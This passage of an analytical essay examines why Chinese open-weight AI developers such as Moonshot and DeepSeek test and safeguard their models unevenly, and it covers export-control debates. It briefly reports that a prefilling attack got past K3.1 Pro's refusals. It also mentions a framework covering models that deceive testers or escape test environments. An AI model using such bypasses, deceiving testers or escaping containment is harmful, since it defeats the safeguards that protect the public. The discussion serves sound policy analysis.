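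Despite these limits, Moonshot's account is good evidence that it cared about preventing misuse. The company identified a dangerous capability before releasing the weights, gave up some performance to reduce it, and published a somewhat unflattering result. A company indifferent to misuse would have had little reason to do any of this.

### Removing knowledge and training refusals

Removing dangerous knowledge suits an open-weight model better than training it to refuse. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a jailbreak or a little retraining can make the model use it. For example, FAR.AI's prefilling attack got past K3.1 Pro's refusals.

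A jailbreak can't bring out knowledge a model never learned. An attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, for example by retraining the model on hacking material or giving it documents to read. This takes more skill and effort than copying a prompt from the internet.

But hacking knowledge is hard to remove, because a model that understands how programs work can often figure out how to break them. Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding skills that make its model useful, which probably helps explain why the released version still solved 81.0% of the tasks. Removal might work better where the danger depends more on specific facts that have few other uses. Removing hacking knowledge also takes it away from people who want to fix security flaws, whereas a refusal can, at least in principle, depend on the user's purpose.

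An attack success rate provides almost no information about this kind of protection, because it measures whether a model complies, not whether its help is useful.

Moonshot's release standard is also relative. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is less capable at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The limit on hacking capability therefore rises whenever closed models improve, and the same capability is easier to misuse in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

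Moonshot counters that open models help defenders, including organisations that need to check old software whose security is rarely reviewed. That benefit is real, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute estimates that open models are now four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

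### Reasons other than indifference

Chinese companies may have less money and computing power to spend on safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says several people there argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese companies with fewer resources for testing. Chinese companies have an interest in making this argument because they want those limits lifted, but it is plausible when the tests are expensive.

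Limited access to chips is a poor explanation for the failures that are easiest to prevent. A company that can train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has the resources to test it against public jailbreaks and add a few dozen safety examples to its training. Access to American chips also does not guarantee good safety practices, since xAI scored lower in the index than Z.ai and Alibaba.

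Competition also discourages testing that delays a release. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to take over much of his own work but wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He argued that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same thing anyway. He was writing about his career, not safety tests, and wasn't speaking for DeepSeek, but his reasoning would apply equally to a safety team that wanted another month for testing.

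American companies are under the same competitive pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Competition may explain why companies everywhere test too little, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek publishes so much less than OpenAI.

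Chinese regulation explains that difference better. Asia Society found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority, while regulators focus on information security and content. A company that follows its regulator's priorities will work on political answers and ordinary harmful content, and may never measure whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. That fits both R1's strict political filtering and the lack of published tests for dangerous capabilities.

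Regulation can't be the whole explanation either. Mistral came last in the index even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI laws. Moonshot is under the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek, but it removed the hacking data, which those rules don't appear to require.

Developers may also believe that the companies using their models should provide the safeguards, as DeepSeek's advice to add a filter suggests. This is sensible for a bank or a hospital, which knows its users and can decide what to block, but it does not stop people who download the weights to misuse them.

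Some people in the industry also see open release as a way to protect the public. Liu feared that a few companies would control the best AI, and wanted it supplied to everyone "in an open and cheap way". He particularly distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a serious argument for publishing weights, but not for weak refusals, since gpt-oss shows that a model can have open weights without them.

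### The Chinese debate about restricting open weights

Chinese officials discussed the dangers of advanced AI more openly in 2026 but had not set mandatory limits for the most capable models. In September, the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Antipov, it covers models that improve themselves, deceive their testers, get around safeguards or escape from a closed test environment. But it sets no binding thresholds at which a developer must act, and China has no compulsory test for dangerous capabilities.

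The Chinese government also wants people to adopt AI quickly. It aims for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. SemiAnalysis concluded that Chinese safety policy does more to control services already in use than to slow the development and release of new models.

However, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Li describes this as part of the competition with Washington, in which both governments are tightening their control over advanced AI. Controls with that purpose could keep valuable technology in China without doing much to stop people there from misusing it.

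In October, China proposed export controls that deal with misuse more directly. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. It cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems.

It is unclear whether the draft would treat a general model with strong hacking skills as such a tool, or the publication of its weights as an export. If it did, Moonshot and its competitors might need permission before releasing their most capable models. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft came out, which was too soon to have retrained the model in response, although the company may have expected such rules.
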